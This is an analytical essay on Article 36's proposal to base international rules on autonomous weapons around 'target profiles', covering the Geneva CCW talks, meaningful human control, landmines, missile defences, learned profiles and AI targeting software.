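# Target profiles: Article 36's account of autonomous weapons

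## Article 36, the Geneva talks and the origin of the idea

Autonomous weapons find and strike targets without a person choosing each one. Article 36, a British non-profit group, describes a process in which sensors collect data, a machine compares the data with a stored description of a target, and the system applies force when the two match, without anyone assessing the data in between. The group calls the stored description a "target profile". In *Target profiles*, a discussion paper that Article 36 published in August 2019, Richard Moyes proposed that governments build their rules for autonomous weapons around this concept.

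### The group and the provision behind its name

Article 36 works on the policy and law of weapons, including explosive, nuclear and autonomous weapons, and writes mainly for governments and diplomats. Moyes, who runs it, told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in June 2023 that he had started in landmine clearance and bomb disposal and moved on to developing new international rules for weapons (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). His 2019 paper reflects that background by using the landmine as the simplest example of a machine that waits for something to match its target profile.

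Moyes and Article 36 are not neutral. Article 36 called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012 and hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots a year later (Article 36, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*, 2013). By 2023, Moyes was coordinating the coalition that grew out of that campaign. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, Article 36 (2024) asked for a treaty banning systems that target people directly and regulating most others.

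The name comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to check whether international law would forbid its use, a process lawyers call a weapons review. Each state carries out its own reviews, and Britain, for one, does not publish the results.

Many governments have proposed better weapons reviews as the answer to autonomous weapons, but the group named after the provision thinks this is not enough. *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Article 36, 2016) argues that reviewers test a weapon against existing legal rules, so if the spread of autonomous weapons stretches the meaning of those rules, the reviews will become more permissive too. At a March 2016 meeting, reported by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), Colonel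 Zhang Xinli of China's defence ministry asked how closely a simulated environment can match a battlefield. He also warned that relying too much on domestic reviews could give legal cover to a weapon that nobody should have developed.

### The talks in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. The subject reached the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013. That November the CCW's member states agreed by consensus to take it up, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) called a rare feat in disarmament diplomacy. Three informal meetings of experts followed, in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016.

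At the end of 2016 the member states replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. As Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* explains, the GGE is open to every state, whether or not it has joined the treaty, and to international organisations and non-governmental groups, which is why Article 36 can speak there. The GGE adopts its conclusions by consensus, so one state can hold up a text that all the others accept. In its 2024 submission, Article 36 complained that this lets the states most invested in military technology stop the majority from moving ahead, and it asked for negotiations in a forum that no single country can block.

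The talks were about "lethal autonomous weapons systems", but in 2019 there was still no agreed definition of the term. Moyes's paper cites a joint statement of April 2018 in which France and Germany confined the discussion to fully autonomous weapons, "which do not exist to date". Switzerland argued a few months later that a weapon could be simple and unintelligent in design and still be highly autonomous in the functions that mattered, selecting and attacking targets. On that reading, the talks could cover weapons that armies had owned for decades.

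### The legal terms

Both sides of that argument appeal to international humanitarian law, which governs how armed conflict is fought, and a few of its terms recur throughout the debate.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes to the fighting and attacking it offers a military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Because this depends on more than the type of object, the same building can be a lawful target one week and protected the next. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm a commander expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. No formula determines when harm becomes excessive, and Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) stressed that a person has to decide this by moral judgement.

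Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions in attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods with a view to limiting harm to civilians, and cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Persons hors de combat ("out of the fight") are those who have surrendered, have been captured, or are too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. Nobody may attack them, even though they were lawful targets before.

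Much of Article 36's argument depends on the word "attack". Commanders must make these legal judgements for each attack, which can include several shots at several objects. An attack needs some limits in space and time, but the law gives no figure for either. Article 36 fears that autonomous weapons will stretch these limits until a whole operation counts as a single attack. A commander could then approve the operation on its broad expected results, even though it included individual strikes that would have been unlawful if judged separately.

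### Meaningful human control, 2013 to 2016

Article 36's first answer to this was the phrase "meaningful human control". In *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, researchers at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credit the group with coining it. The phrase came out of a dispute with the British government. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, assured Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds, and had called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. According to the note, this would be entirely legal if the system could be shown to assess the legal principles properly.

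In *Killer Robots*, its April 2013 reply, Article 36 observed that someone always sets at least some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" alone excludes very little. It asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks and named three requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the system has proposed a given object as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

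By April 2016 the group had a fuller account, which Moyes developed with Heather Roff, a political scientist then at Oxford and Arizona State University. It starts from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding why, does not exercise control in any real sense. Four key elements follow:

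- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology. The weapon responds in expected ways, seldom fails and fails safely, and its ordinary users can understand how it works.
- Accurate information for the user: what the attack is meant to achieve, how the weapon works and what surroundings it will operate in.
- Timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time.
- Accountability to a certain standard, which extends past the commander to those who build and maintain the system and supply the information.

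The second element contains most of the reasoning that later went into target profiles. On this account, predictability depends at least as much on how a weapon interacts with its surroundings as on the weapon itself. The larger the area in which the weapon operates on its own, and the longer it operates, the less the commander knows about what it will encounter. People and vehicles come and go, and the commander's aims may change. The group accepts that a commander may understand a large stretch of open sea better than a small area on land. But in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer duration always mean less control.

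Diplomats complained that "meaningful" was vague. Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states had said what control must consist of, and in a later paper, *Evaluating human control*, it called the phrase a placeholder. This seems a fair defence of the adjective, but in making it Article 36 also concedes that the phrase sets no threshold. The four elements don't set one either. In the group's own example, a weapon that strikes the individual vehicles of an armoured group might be acceptable if the commander knows the bounded area where the vehicles are. If the same vehicles were spread over a larger and larger area, the commander's knowledge would at some point become too limited to support a legal judgement, but neither existing law nor the four elements define that point.

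A more substantive disagreement was about the stage at which control must happen. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) divided control into three layers: design and training before a conflict, the conduct of attacks during it, and accountability afterwards. They considered all three important but insisted on control at the tactical level, the lowest at which somebody has to make a legal judgement. In their view, orders from a general at the operational or strategic level cannot replace tactical control, and a machine may not go from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to.

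At the ICRC's meeting in March 2016, Merel Ekelhof of VU University Amsterdam emphasized planning instead. Her example was the Israeli Harpy, a munition that searches a predefined area for hostile radar signals and that nobody can redirect once it is active. She pointed out that before the launch, people have set the objectives, gathered intelligence, developed the targets, chosen the weapon and limited its area and time. In her view, they can remain in control through that process, although no one directly controls the final selection of a target. Roff and Moyes also counted planning and limits on use as part of control. The central question is whether careful planning can justify a broad release of force or whether each attack within it needs its own judgement. The answer depends on how large an attack may be.

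### From "proxy data" to "target profiles"

While Article 36 was working out its general account of control, it was also developing a narrower idea about how machines recognise targets. Moyes notes in the 2019 paper that many of the group's earlier papers used the term "proxy data" for what he now calls a "target profile". The idea goes back at least to the group's 2013 memorandum for CCW delegates, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, which uses the term "proxy indicators". These are features, such as heat or shape, that a weapon's sensors can detect and that stand in for the target itself.

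The memorandum's example is the sensor-fused weapon, a munition such as the SMArt 155 or the BONUS. A commander chooses an area and launches the munition over it. Its sensors search for an object that fits set parameters, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the munition strikes the first match. Other vehicles' engines are also hot, and the group warned that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could fit the same parameters. It asked how a commander can apply the law without knowing what else the weapon might hit.

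Article 36 was already using the newer term by April 2016. In *Key elements of meaningful human control*, the group wrote that a commander needs to know a weapon's target "profiles", meaning the types of object the weapon will treat as targets "whether these are the commander's intended targets or not".

Roff supplied the other half of the framing that month. Moyes credits her with a distinction she drew at the CCW's informal meeting, whose programme lists her as a speaker on 11 April (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs [UNODA], 2016). Some weapons apply force at a "where and when", as when an artillery crew fires at a place and a moment because a commander has judged that the target will be there. Others apply force to a "what". The commander chooses a type of thing, an area and a period, and the weapon's sensors determine exactly where and when to strike. Roff had described such weapons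 to the ICRC's meeting in March, noting that those in service fire only at objects that match a library of targets.

Moyes combined these ideas in a statement to the GGE on 26 March 2019. He told delegates that the systems under discussion compare sensor data with a built-in description of a target (Article 36, 2019). He called this description a "target profile", crediting the term to a delegation that had spoken earlier. He also asked whether some ways of describing a target might be unacceptable, especially reducing a human being to a pattern of sensor data. *'Target profiles' as a basis for rules relating to autonomy* (Moyes, 2019) announced a longer paper on 2 August and described it as building on that statement. The longer paper also cites British and defence-industry uses of the term. Moyes's contribution was to propose organising definitions and rules around it.

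The paper addressed a deadlock over the subject of the talks. Moyes thought that some states preferred a narrow, futuristic definition because they feared restrictions on weapons they already owned. Several wanted to separate "autonomous" systems from "automatic" ones. He objected that they were dividing up a category nobody had yet described. He argued that every proposed definition assumed the same sequence of sensing, analysis and force without human action in between, and that delegates could agree on this sequence before debating which systems within the category should be banned. He also challenged the states that called existing law sufficient. It was not clear to him that they agreed on what the law required, and he ended the paper with a list of specific questions for them, such as whether a target profile may change after someone has activated the weapon.

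He did not expect the GGE to act on any of this soon. It was busy with another round of "guiding principles" which, in his view, avoided the political choices that mattered. He offered the paper instead to a future group of states, international organisations and campaigners that might want to write a treaty.

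## What a target profile is and which weapons it covers

### From sensor to strike

Article 36's 2019 paper calls the sequence of sensing, machine analysis and force the "sensor-analysis-force process". People decide when and over what area the process may run, and the system carries out the steps.

The steps can be split between machines, so a radar on one ship and a launcher on another can form a single system. The process can also run for only part of the weapon's flight. A drone could fly for six hours and compare sensor data with its target profile only in the last ten minutes. According to Moyes, those ten minutes are the period the commander has to control.

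The target profile belongs to the analysis step. It is the set of conditions under which the system applies force, and sensor data must meet at least some of them. A target profile doesn't require a computer, since a spring that gives way under a certain weight is one in physical form. The sensors limit what a profile can contain, so a weapon with only a pressure sensor can represent a target only as pressure. Certain torpedoes use sound, some anti-armour munitions use heat and shape, and some missile defences use radar signatures.

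An artillery shell needs no target profile, because it lands in the same place even if the tank it was meant for has left. It is the standard case of Roff's "where and when" because a person has decided that force should fall at that place and time, even if the intelligence is wrong or a computer does the aiming. Some shells carry a sensor that sets off the explosive at the last moment, but Moyes says in an endnote that the shell's trajectory makes the trigger inevitable, so the sensor has no real part in determining what the shell hits.

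When a weapon strikes whatever fits a description, the commander learns only afterwards where it struck. Such weapons let armies hit things they have not located, react faster than a human crew, and keep a threat in place for days. But the commander who uses one also authorises a strike on everything else in the area that fits the description.

### Landmines

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". This definition describes the designer's intention, though the mine itself may use only a spring, which gives it a target profile of "more than 10 kg". An enemy soldier matches this profile, but so does a farmer, a child, a goat or a vehicle.

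In Moyes's illustration, an anti-vehicle mine has a profile of "more than 150 kg". That excludes most people on foot but includes a village bus as well as an army lorry. Anything that fits this profile also fits the anti-personnel profile of more than 10 kg. Real thresholds vary. In *Target profiles and labels*, a podcast by Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), Moyes put the figure for anti-vehicle mines at "maybe 30, 50 kilograms or more", which would include most adults.

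Even a trigger level of 150 kg, which is common for anti-vehicle mines, does not reliably protect people, because a mine responds to force and a landing foot presses harder than a standing one. Moyes cites 2001 research by sports scientists at Loughborough University for Landmine Action, a British campaign group. They found that a skipping child can quite easily exceed 150 kg, and that a person jumping down from a light goods vehicle can also set off such a mine.

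Governments have already argued about conditions of this kind. The negotiators of the Mine Ban Treaty had to deal with anti-handling devices, which explode a mine when someone tampers with it and so add a condition that people are far more likely to meet than vehicles. In 2003, CCW delegates debated sensitive fuzes, which react to light contact. The concern in both cases was that an anti-vehicle mine's target profile might resemble that of an anti-personnel mine too closely. Moyes concludes that states already accept that the law can regulate target profiles.

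The precedent exists but is weaker than he suggests. States discussed the profiles, but the treaty defines an anti-personnel mine mainly by what it is designed to do. On a literal reading, a mine built for vehicles is therefore outside the ban even if a skipping child can detonate it. The treaty also says that an anti-handling device does not by itself turn an anti-vehicle mine into an anti-personnel one. ICRC's *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* (2025) notes that anti-vehicle mines remain under the CCW's Amended Protocol II, which regulates them without banning them.

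### The same weapon in different places

Moyes's other main example is a weapon that detects vehicles by their engine heat and strikes them. He gives no numbers, so the figures here are invented. Suppose an area contains 10 military and 40 civilian vehicles, all with hot engines and all matching the target profile equally well. A munition that strikes one of them has a 20% chance of hitting a military vehicle. Five munitions, each striking a different vehicle, would on average destroy one military vehicle and four civilian ones. In a stretch of desert where the 10 military vehicles are the only ones present, the same weapon would have a 100% chance of hitting a military vehicle.

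A commander can only make this calculation if they know that civilian engines also match the target profile. Moyes therefore objects to testing such a weapon only on armoured vehicles and then telling commanders that it "targets armoured vehicles". Testers also have to find out what else triggers it.

Designers can narrow the profile by adding conditions. Suppose a second condition, the outline of an armoured vehicle, excludes 36 of the 40 civilian vehicles and two military ones under camouflage nets. Eight military and four civilian vehicles still match, so the chance of hitting a military one rises to 67%, but the weapon misses the two hidden targets, which are false negatives. A very narrow profile, such as the sound of one enemy warship, produces few false positives but is of little use against anything else. A crude profile works against more targets but needs tighter control over where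 and when people use it.

The risk to civilians also depends on where an army uses the weapon. If the improved weapon operates in a city with 400 civilian vehicles and still excludes nine in ten of them, its profile matches 40 civilian vehicles and the eight military ones. The chance of hitting a military vehicle falls to 17%, slightly lower than the crude weapon's chance in the original area. This gives some support to Elizabeth Minor's point in the 2021 podcast that more precise weapons do not automatically mean less harm to civilians, because much depends on how armies use them. Minor is an adviser to Article 36.

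### Cases near the boundary

Missile defences on ships clearly fit the definition. Their target profile may combine a radar signature with a speed and a direction. The American Phalanx gun entered service in 1980. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, writes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that it searches for targets, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and assesses the result without operator input during the engagement. Few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile, and crews usually set tight limits on where and for how long such systems operate. Minor points out that missile defences have nevertheless fired on civilian aircraft that matched their profiles.

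Moyes considers a version of the system that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. The profile then has the form "x, unless y is near". He thinks this is manageable at sea, where protected objects take only a few, recognisable forms, as long as the crew doesn't treat it as a reason to leave the system running or to supervise it less.

A missile guided to an object that a person has picked is outside the main category, although it also uses sensors and nobody sets the exact time and place of impact. Moyes puts such weapons in a separate category because a person has assessed the particular object, or at least its trace on a sensor, for instance by choosing one radar signal to attack.

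It can be hard to distinguish guided missiles from weapons that apply target profiles. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch, so the operator expects the seeker to find the right object but has not checked what it finds. Sari observes that if operators allow the seeker to lock on to any member of a class within a search area, the missile is selecting its own target. Small drones raise the same problem. *Stop Saying "AI"*, a 2026 article on military AI, discusses "last mile targeting", in which software guides a weapon that has lost its connection to the operator. The drone is applying a target profile if its software can switch from the vehicle the operator marked to another that looks similar; otherwise, it belongs with the guided missiles.

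Engineers can also train a profile on examples instead of writing it themselves. The weapon still has a target profile, since some pattern of data still triggers force, but people may be unable to state what the pattern is. Anyone who knows the 10 kg threshold can list the things that will set off a mine, but engineers have to test a learned profile to find out what will trigger it. Moyes warns that the false positives may not resemble the target in any way a human would notice.

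A system that forms its own profile after activation is the hardest of these cases for the definition. Germany described something close to this in March 2019, when it said that autonomous systems assess a changing situation "without reference to a set of pre-defined goals". Moyes replies that such a system would still need some structure to get from sensing to force, so it would still have a target profile, though he suggests banning profiles that change during use. The definition therefore still holds, but it is less informative here, because the commander would have no profile to consult at launch to know what to expect, as they would with a mine.

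The Turkish Kargu-2 drone is the most frequently cited example of a fully autonomous weapon. A UN panel reported that forces in Libya used it in March 2020 with a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari notes that the panel's account does not establish that the drone developed or validated targets on board. He thinks a weapon that carries out the whole targeting process is unrealistic for now, because it would need the data and computing power of an intelligence headquarters.

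### Software that only recommends targets

Much of the current argument about AI in war concerns software that suggests targets to people. Israel's Habsora system, also known as the Gospel, reportedly cross-references telephone data, images and locations to suggest what to attack. Sari does not count such software as a weapon, because at least one human decision separates its output from any use of force. The software falls outside Moyes's definition for the same reason. If it supplies an address and an aircraft bombs it, the strike is a "where and when" attack, in the same category as the artillery shell.

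Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026), published on 27 March 2026, calls on states to stop using AI-driven target recommendations until international rules are in place. Under the proposed rules, such systems could not be the primary basis for life and death decisions. States would have to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results, and people could refuse to let these systems use their personal data. Guyot and Moyes describe the pattern so far as more attacks "with scant human evaluation", but their short statement gives no figures.

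Others have reached similar conclusions. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that today's recommendation systems preserve human control only nominally, because large numbers of targets and short decision times leave little room for review. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that militaries are rapidly bringing AI into decisions about whom to target. For this reason, Dorsey and Bo's *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2026) urges regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons.

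An approach based on sensors misses this harm, at least on its face. The test is whether a person assesses the data before the system applies force, and recommendation software passes once an officer approves the strike, however hastily. One remedy would be to read "assesses" strictly. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States accepted that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve a weapon's recommendations exercises little if any judgment. On a strict reading, no person has assessed the data before such a strike.

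But then whether the same equipment counted as an autonomous weapon would depend on how careful the officer was that day, which no inspector could tell by examining it. Much of the data also comes from telephone records and databases, not from a weapon's sensors. Guyot and Moyes call for additional rules instead of stretching the older definition, which seems the better course. However, a state could then obey every rule about target profiles and still kill people on a computer's recommendation.

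In *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, Wyatt warns that human control achieves little without robust verification and training, a problem older than AI. Wyatt's example is Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that a US warship shot down in 1988. The warship's crew had a highly automated combat system and made the decision to fire themselves.

### A broad class or a narrow one

The main objection to Moyes's definition is that it covers too much. It includes landmines and missile defences that navies have used for decades, while in 2018 France and Germany wanted to discuss only fully autonomous weapons that did not yet exist.

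*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collected twelve official definitions and found several very narrow. France required a total absence of human supervision, with no link to the chain of command. Britain required a machine able to understand "higher-level intent". China listed five characteristics, including that nobody could stop the device once it had started. Wyatt points out that this excludes even Phalanx, because an operator can override it. Taddeo and Blanchard object that a government can renounce weapons defined this narrowly without giving up anything it might build.

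That criticism works well against the British and Chinese definitions, but less well against those who separate "automatic" from "autonomous" weapons by predictability. NATO says an automated system follows preset rules to a predictable outcome, while an autonomous system may take an unpredictable course. In 2017 Norway set aside highly automatic weapons that operate within tight limits of space and time. These distinctions are not just evasions, because a commander's ability to predict what a weapon will do matters to almost every legal judgement about using it.

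Moyes accepts that predictability matters, but replies that delegates can't sensibly divide a class of weapons before they have described it. Logically, this claim is too strong, because diplomats could ban weapons with one distinctive feature, such as the ability to rewrite their own target profiles, without agreeing on a name for everything else.

A common description of weapons that use target profiles is useful for drafting rules. Amended Protocol II, for example, defines a mine broadly, as a munition that a person or a vehicle sets off, and has separate, stricter provisions for anti-personnel mines. States that accepted the broad definition did not accept a ban on every mine. With a common description, those who rely on the word "automatic" also have more reason to say how predictable a weapon has to be to qualify.

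The reply does not address the fear behind the objection. Moyes presents the class as a neutral description, and in the podcast he says that Article 36 does not want to prohibit everything in it. Yet in his 2019 paper he also argues that every weapon in the class should be subject to legal rules. A navy with missile defences therefore has a reason to resist the definition before anyone has written those rules. Stop Killer Robots (2025) nonetheless urged the GGE to keep its characterisation broad, in a September 2025 statement that Minor delivered.

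### "Select and engage"

The best-known alternative to Moyes's definition comes from US military policy and is about as broad. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. The United States says it wrote this definition to describe weapons such as Phalanx and the Aegis ship defence system. It also rejects definitions based on how sophisticated the machine is, comparing the choice of algorithm to the choice between solid and liquid rocket fuel. On this point, the US position is closer to Article 36's than to those France and Germany took in 2018.

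The difficulty is the word "select", which Sari says can be read in two ways. It may cover both the operator's choice of a category of target and the machine's finding of a particular example, or only the machine's part. Britain told the GGE in April 2018 that Phalanx can detect targets that fit a controller's parameters but cannot both detect and select them by its own reasoning. So two allies described the same gun in opposite ways. Moyes's terms avoid this dispute because people design the target profile and the machine finds the match.

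His definition also contains an uncertain term, because someone must still decide what counts as a human assessment of sensor data. "Select and engage" has the further advantage that armed forces already use it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the American definitions instead of replacing them, even though their meaning is still disputed. The two approaches can be combined. In 2017 the Netherlands described a weapon that "selects and engages targets matching certain predefined criteria", and such criteria are very close to a target profile.

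Whether a definition of autonomous weapons covers mines can depend on whether it refers to target profiles or to selecting targets. Moyes includes mines because they have target profiles. Sari argues that mines do not select targets, because they typically react to whatever touches them, without applying discriminating criteria or choosing between alternatives. That is persuasive for a mine triggered by a spring set at 10 kg. But Russia told CCW delegates in 2003 that modern anti-vehicle mines had fuzes able to classify an object with a probability above 0.95. If selecting means matching an object against a description, such a mine selects its targets, and states that want to keep it out of a treaty on autonomous weapons would have to exclude it by name.

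## Rules for human control built on target profiles

A landmine, a ship's missile defences and a drone that hunts soldiers all use target profiles, so governments cannot decide which of them to ban from the definition alone. In November 2019 Article 36 proposed rules for the whole class in *Autonomy in weapons systems*, a policy note by Moyes.

The argument behind the rules starts with what commanders don't know when they activate such a weapon: exactly where and when it will apply force, and exactly what will trigger it. The trigger is uncertain because a target profile only approximates what its designers intended. Each problem makes the other worse. A heat profile that also matches tractors does no harm where there are no tractors, but a commander can be sure there are none only within a limited area and for a limited time.

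Commanders cannot make the legal judgements each attack requires without knowing what the weapon reacts to and what it is likely to encounter. Moyes concludes that they must be able to understand the profile and must limit where and for how long the weapon applies it. The note turns this into a structure with three parts:

- A broad scope. The rules cover the whole class of weapons that use target profiles.
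- Two bans within that scope. One covers systems that use sensors to identify people as targets. The other covers systems too complex for anyone to control meaningfully, including those whose profiles commanders cannot understand and those that change their own profiles during use.
- Duties for everything else, so that users understand their weapons and keep each use within limits.

The ban on targeting people has little to do with what commanders know. A commander could easily understand a profile such as "anything warm and upright" and apply it to one field for ten minutes. In *Machines not targeting people*, a podcast by Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), Moyes defends the ban on moral and precautionary grounds and says that existing law does not straightforwardly demand it.

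### Profiles that represent people

A weapon that targets people has to represent them by something its sensors can detect, such as body heat, a face or a uniform. In the August 2019 paper, Article 36 objects that such a weapon reduces people to data points and kills them merely as "possessors of certain sensor-identifiable characteristics". The objection applies to soldiers as well as civilians, and would hold even if the weapon never made a mistake. Maya Brehm develops it in Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019). She argues that people who may lawfully attack someone can still decide not to, and others can demand their reasons afterwards, whereas a weapon that matches data to a profile cannot make that choice.

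But human soldiers also judge people by outward signs, and they often see less than a sensor would. Wood (2026) points out in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that a pilot who repeatedly strafes a position has almost no way to tell whether the first pass left wounded soldiers, whom it is illegal to attack. Legally, the pilot is judged on the information reasonably available. An artillery crew may never see its victims. If it is wrong to kill people without recognising them as human beings, then much lawful warfare is already wrong for the same reason.

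Moyes can answer that before the artillery fires, somebody has judged that the enemy is at that place at that time. This difference is real, but it means the wrong is the lack of human judgement, not the use of data. The same judgement is missing when a weapon picks out a vehicle.

That is awkward for the proposed ban, which covers profiles that represent people but not every weapon that kills them. A munition that matches the heat of a tank's engine would stay legal even though it kills the crew. In the podcast, Minor leaves vehicles and buildings with people inside to the other rules. Brehm concedes many of her objections apply equally to weapons aimed at objects, though she thinks some limited uses may be justifiable. She also lists older rules that single out weapons used against people, such as the bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers. These are precedents for treating such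 weapons separately, but they don't justify leaving weapons that kill a tank's crew out of the ban.

The risk of error better explains the line between objects and people. A tank is a military object by its nature, while a person's status can change in seconds. Soldiers become protected once they are hors de combat, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Brehm notes that detecting a firearm, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures and location, would not settle whether someone is a lawful target.

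Bias makes such errors more likely for some people than for others. Moyes cites the suggestion that American drone strike assessments could assume "military-age" men to be combatants. A profile trained on data shaped by that assumption could repeat it even if no one had explicitly specified it. Using the weapon only where there are no civilians would not remove the problem, because wounded and surrendering soldiers would still be there. It would also shift responsibility for civilians' safety onto civilians themselves, who would have to stay out of the area.

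Wood thinks critics exaggerate these difficulties. The law protects soldiers who "clearly" express an intention to surrender, and he says machines can already recognise uniforms and gestures such as raised hands. Where fighters wear no uniform, a machine could hold its fire until someone visibly joined the fighting, as human soldiers often must. He accepts that some forms of participation, such as acting as a lookout, are hard to detect.

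Wood also imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians among the staff. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognises combat dress and weapons would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it would mistake some mops for rifles and some telephone receivers for pistols. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the duty to minimise civilian harm may even oblige the army to use the drone.

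In this case, more civilians would die under the ban on targeting people. But Wood chose the numbers and compares only two weapons. The ban would still let an army send the same drone with a person choosing each target through its camera, so his argument holds only where jamming or lack of time rules this out. Moyes's precautionary case also depends on effects beyond a single attack. Few armies rely on such weapons yet, and he expects a simple ban to pressure even states that refuse to sign it. These reasons make the ban defensible as a precaution, but the data-points argument would not be enough to justify it.

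### Profiles that commanders cannot understand

Even the makers of a learned profile may be unable to say which features it responds to. The November 2019 note would ban such profiles when, as a result, commanders do not know which conditions actually trigger force.

Three months earlier, Moyes had accepted that commanders don't need to know the exact sensor values, provided testers had found out what triggers the weapon and told them. It is not obvious why testers couldn't do the same for a learned profile.

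Testers can measure a profile's error rate. If the weapon matches none of 1,000 randomly chosen civilian vehicles, they can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 0.3% for vehicles and conditions like those in the test. With a heat threshold, engineers can also predict the result in cases they never tested, since any engine that is hot enough will match.

They cannot do this with a learned profile, because its false positives may look nothing like a tank to a person. Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, point to experiments in which researchers deliberately fooled image-recognition software into classifying turtles as rifles and school buses as ostriches. An enemy would have good reason to do the same.

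Testing can therefore replace some of the missing understanding where the surroundings are simple, resemble the test and give an enemy little chance to interfere. It works much less well as a substitute in a city. This counts against banning all learned profiles, and Article 36 had moved towards this view by May 2024. In its submission to the UN Secretary-General, it asked for a ban on systems that users cannot operate in line with the duties. States would agree on the rule first and then judge whether, say, a learned profile of an enemy tank complied with it. This is close to Wood's test of whether a weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission. However, the ban would be vaguer, since states would have to agree on how much understanding is sufficient.

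Testing is even less useful if the profile changes after activation, because the weapon no longer applies the profile that the testers examined and the commander had in mind when judging the attack. Moyes also sees a loophole in weapons reviews. A state could approve a weapon that can rewrite its profile, then argue that no later rewrite changes the weapon enough to need a new review. The November note would still allow changes that a human commander approves, and armies could load a different approved profile between uses.

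### Limits on each use

Missile defences and munitions that strike vehicles would remain legal, but their users would have to understand what the profile matches, including things they don't intend to hit, and what the warhead does. They would also have to control the area, duration, timing and number of strikes. Moyes also suggests that where military and civilian objects are mixed, armies should either not use a weapon whose profile matches both or first keep civilians out of the area, as CCW rules already require for certain minefields.

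Timing is a separate condition from duration. A commander may know at dawn that only army lorries are using a road. Refugees may have arrived by noon, and a weapon that starts its search then may encounter them even if it searches for only ten minutes.

The number of strikes matters because small risks add up. Suppose each strike has a 5% chance of hitting something other than an intended target, and the errors are independent. The chance of 20 strikes without an error is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one error is about 64%. With five strikes, it would be about 23%.

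Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If a profile matches a common type of bus, the weapon may strike every such bus it finds. In the extreme case, there is a 5% chance that all 20 strikes are errors and a 95% chance that none are. The average is still one error, as it is when errors are independent. A limit on the number of strikes therefore also caps the damage from a repeated mistake.

Article 36 proposes no figures for these limits. Moyes thinks any fixed number of strikes would probably be arbitrary because the weapons differ so much. He asks commanders to set limits that allow them to meet their legal obligations. This is flexible, but states that disagree about those obligations will also disagree about the limits.

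### Profiles of things that must not be hit

Participants in the international talks have suggested several times that weapons could protect civilians by recognising what they must not attack. The usual example is a weapon that switches itself off when it detects an ambulance.

Moyes distrusts this idea, partly because it reverses the legal presumption that people and objects are civilian unless attackers have evidence to the contrary. If a weapon carried a list of protected things, civilians would have to look like something on the list to be spared. Such a profile would also produce errors, since many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances and their markings are not always visible. If the red cross reliably stopped an attack, the emblem could be at risk, presumably because fighters would be tempted to misuse it. Commanders would also have to understand how two sets of profiles interact.

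He worries more broadly that such a safeguard would make commanders more willing to attack places they know little about. If the safeguard halved the civilian harm from each attack but led an army to attack three times as often, total civilian harm would rise by 50%.

None of this makes the safeguard worse than having no safeguard in an attack that would happen anyway. Moyes suggests that commanders should judge the expected harm as though the safeguard did not work. Civilians would then keep whatever protection it gives, and commanders could not use the safeguard to justify an attack.

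### Whether existing law is enough

Some governments reply that international humanitarian law already covers all this. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes a British statement of March 2019 that nobody had produced clear empirical evidence that existing rules were inadequate. Britain considers weapons that fail to meet those rules already illegal to use. Jensen, an American law professor, goes further, arguing that the rules on precautions require an analysis but don't require a human to do it, and that machines may one day do it as well as people or better.

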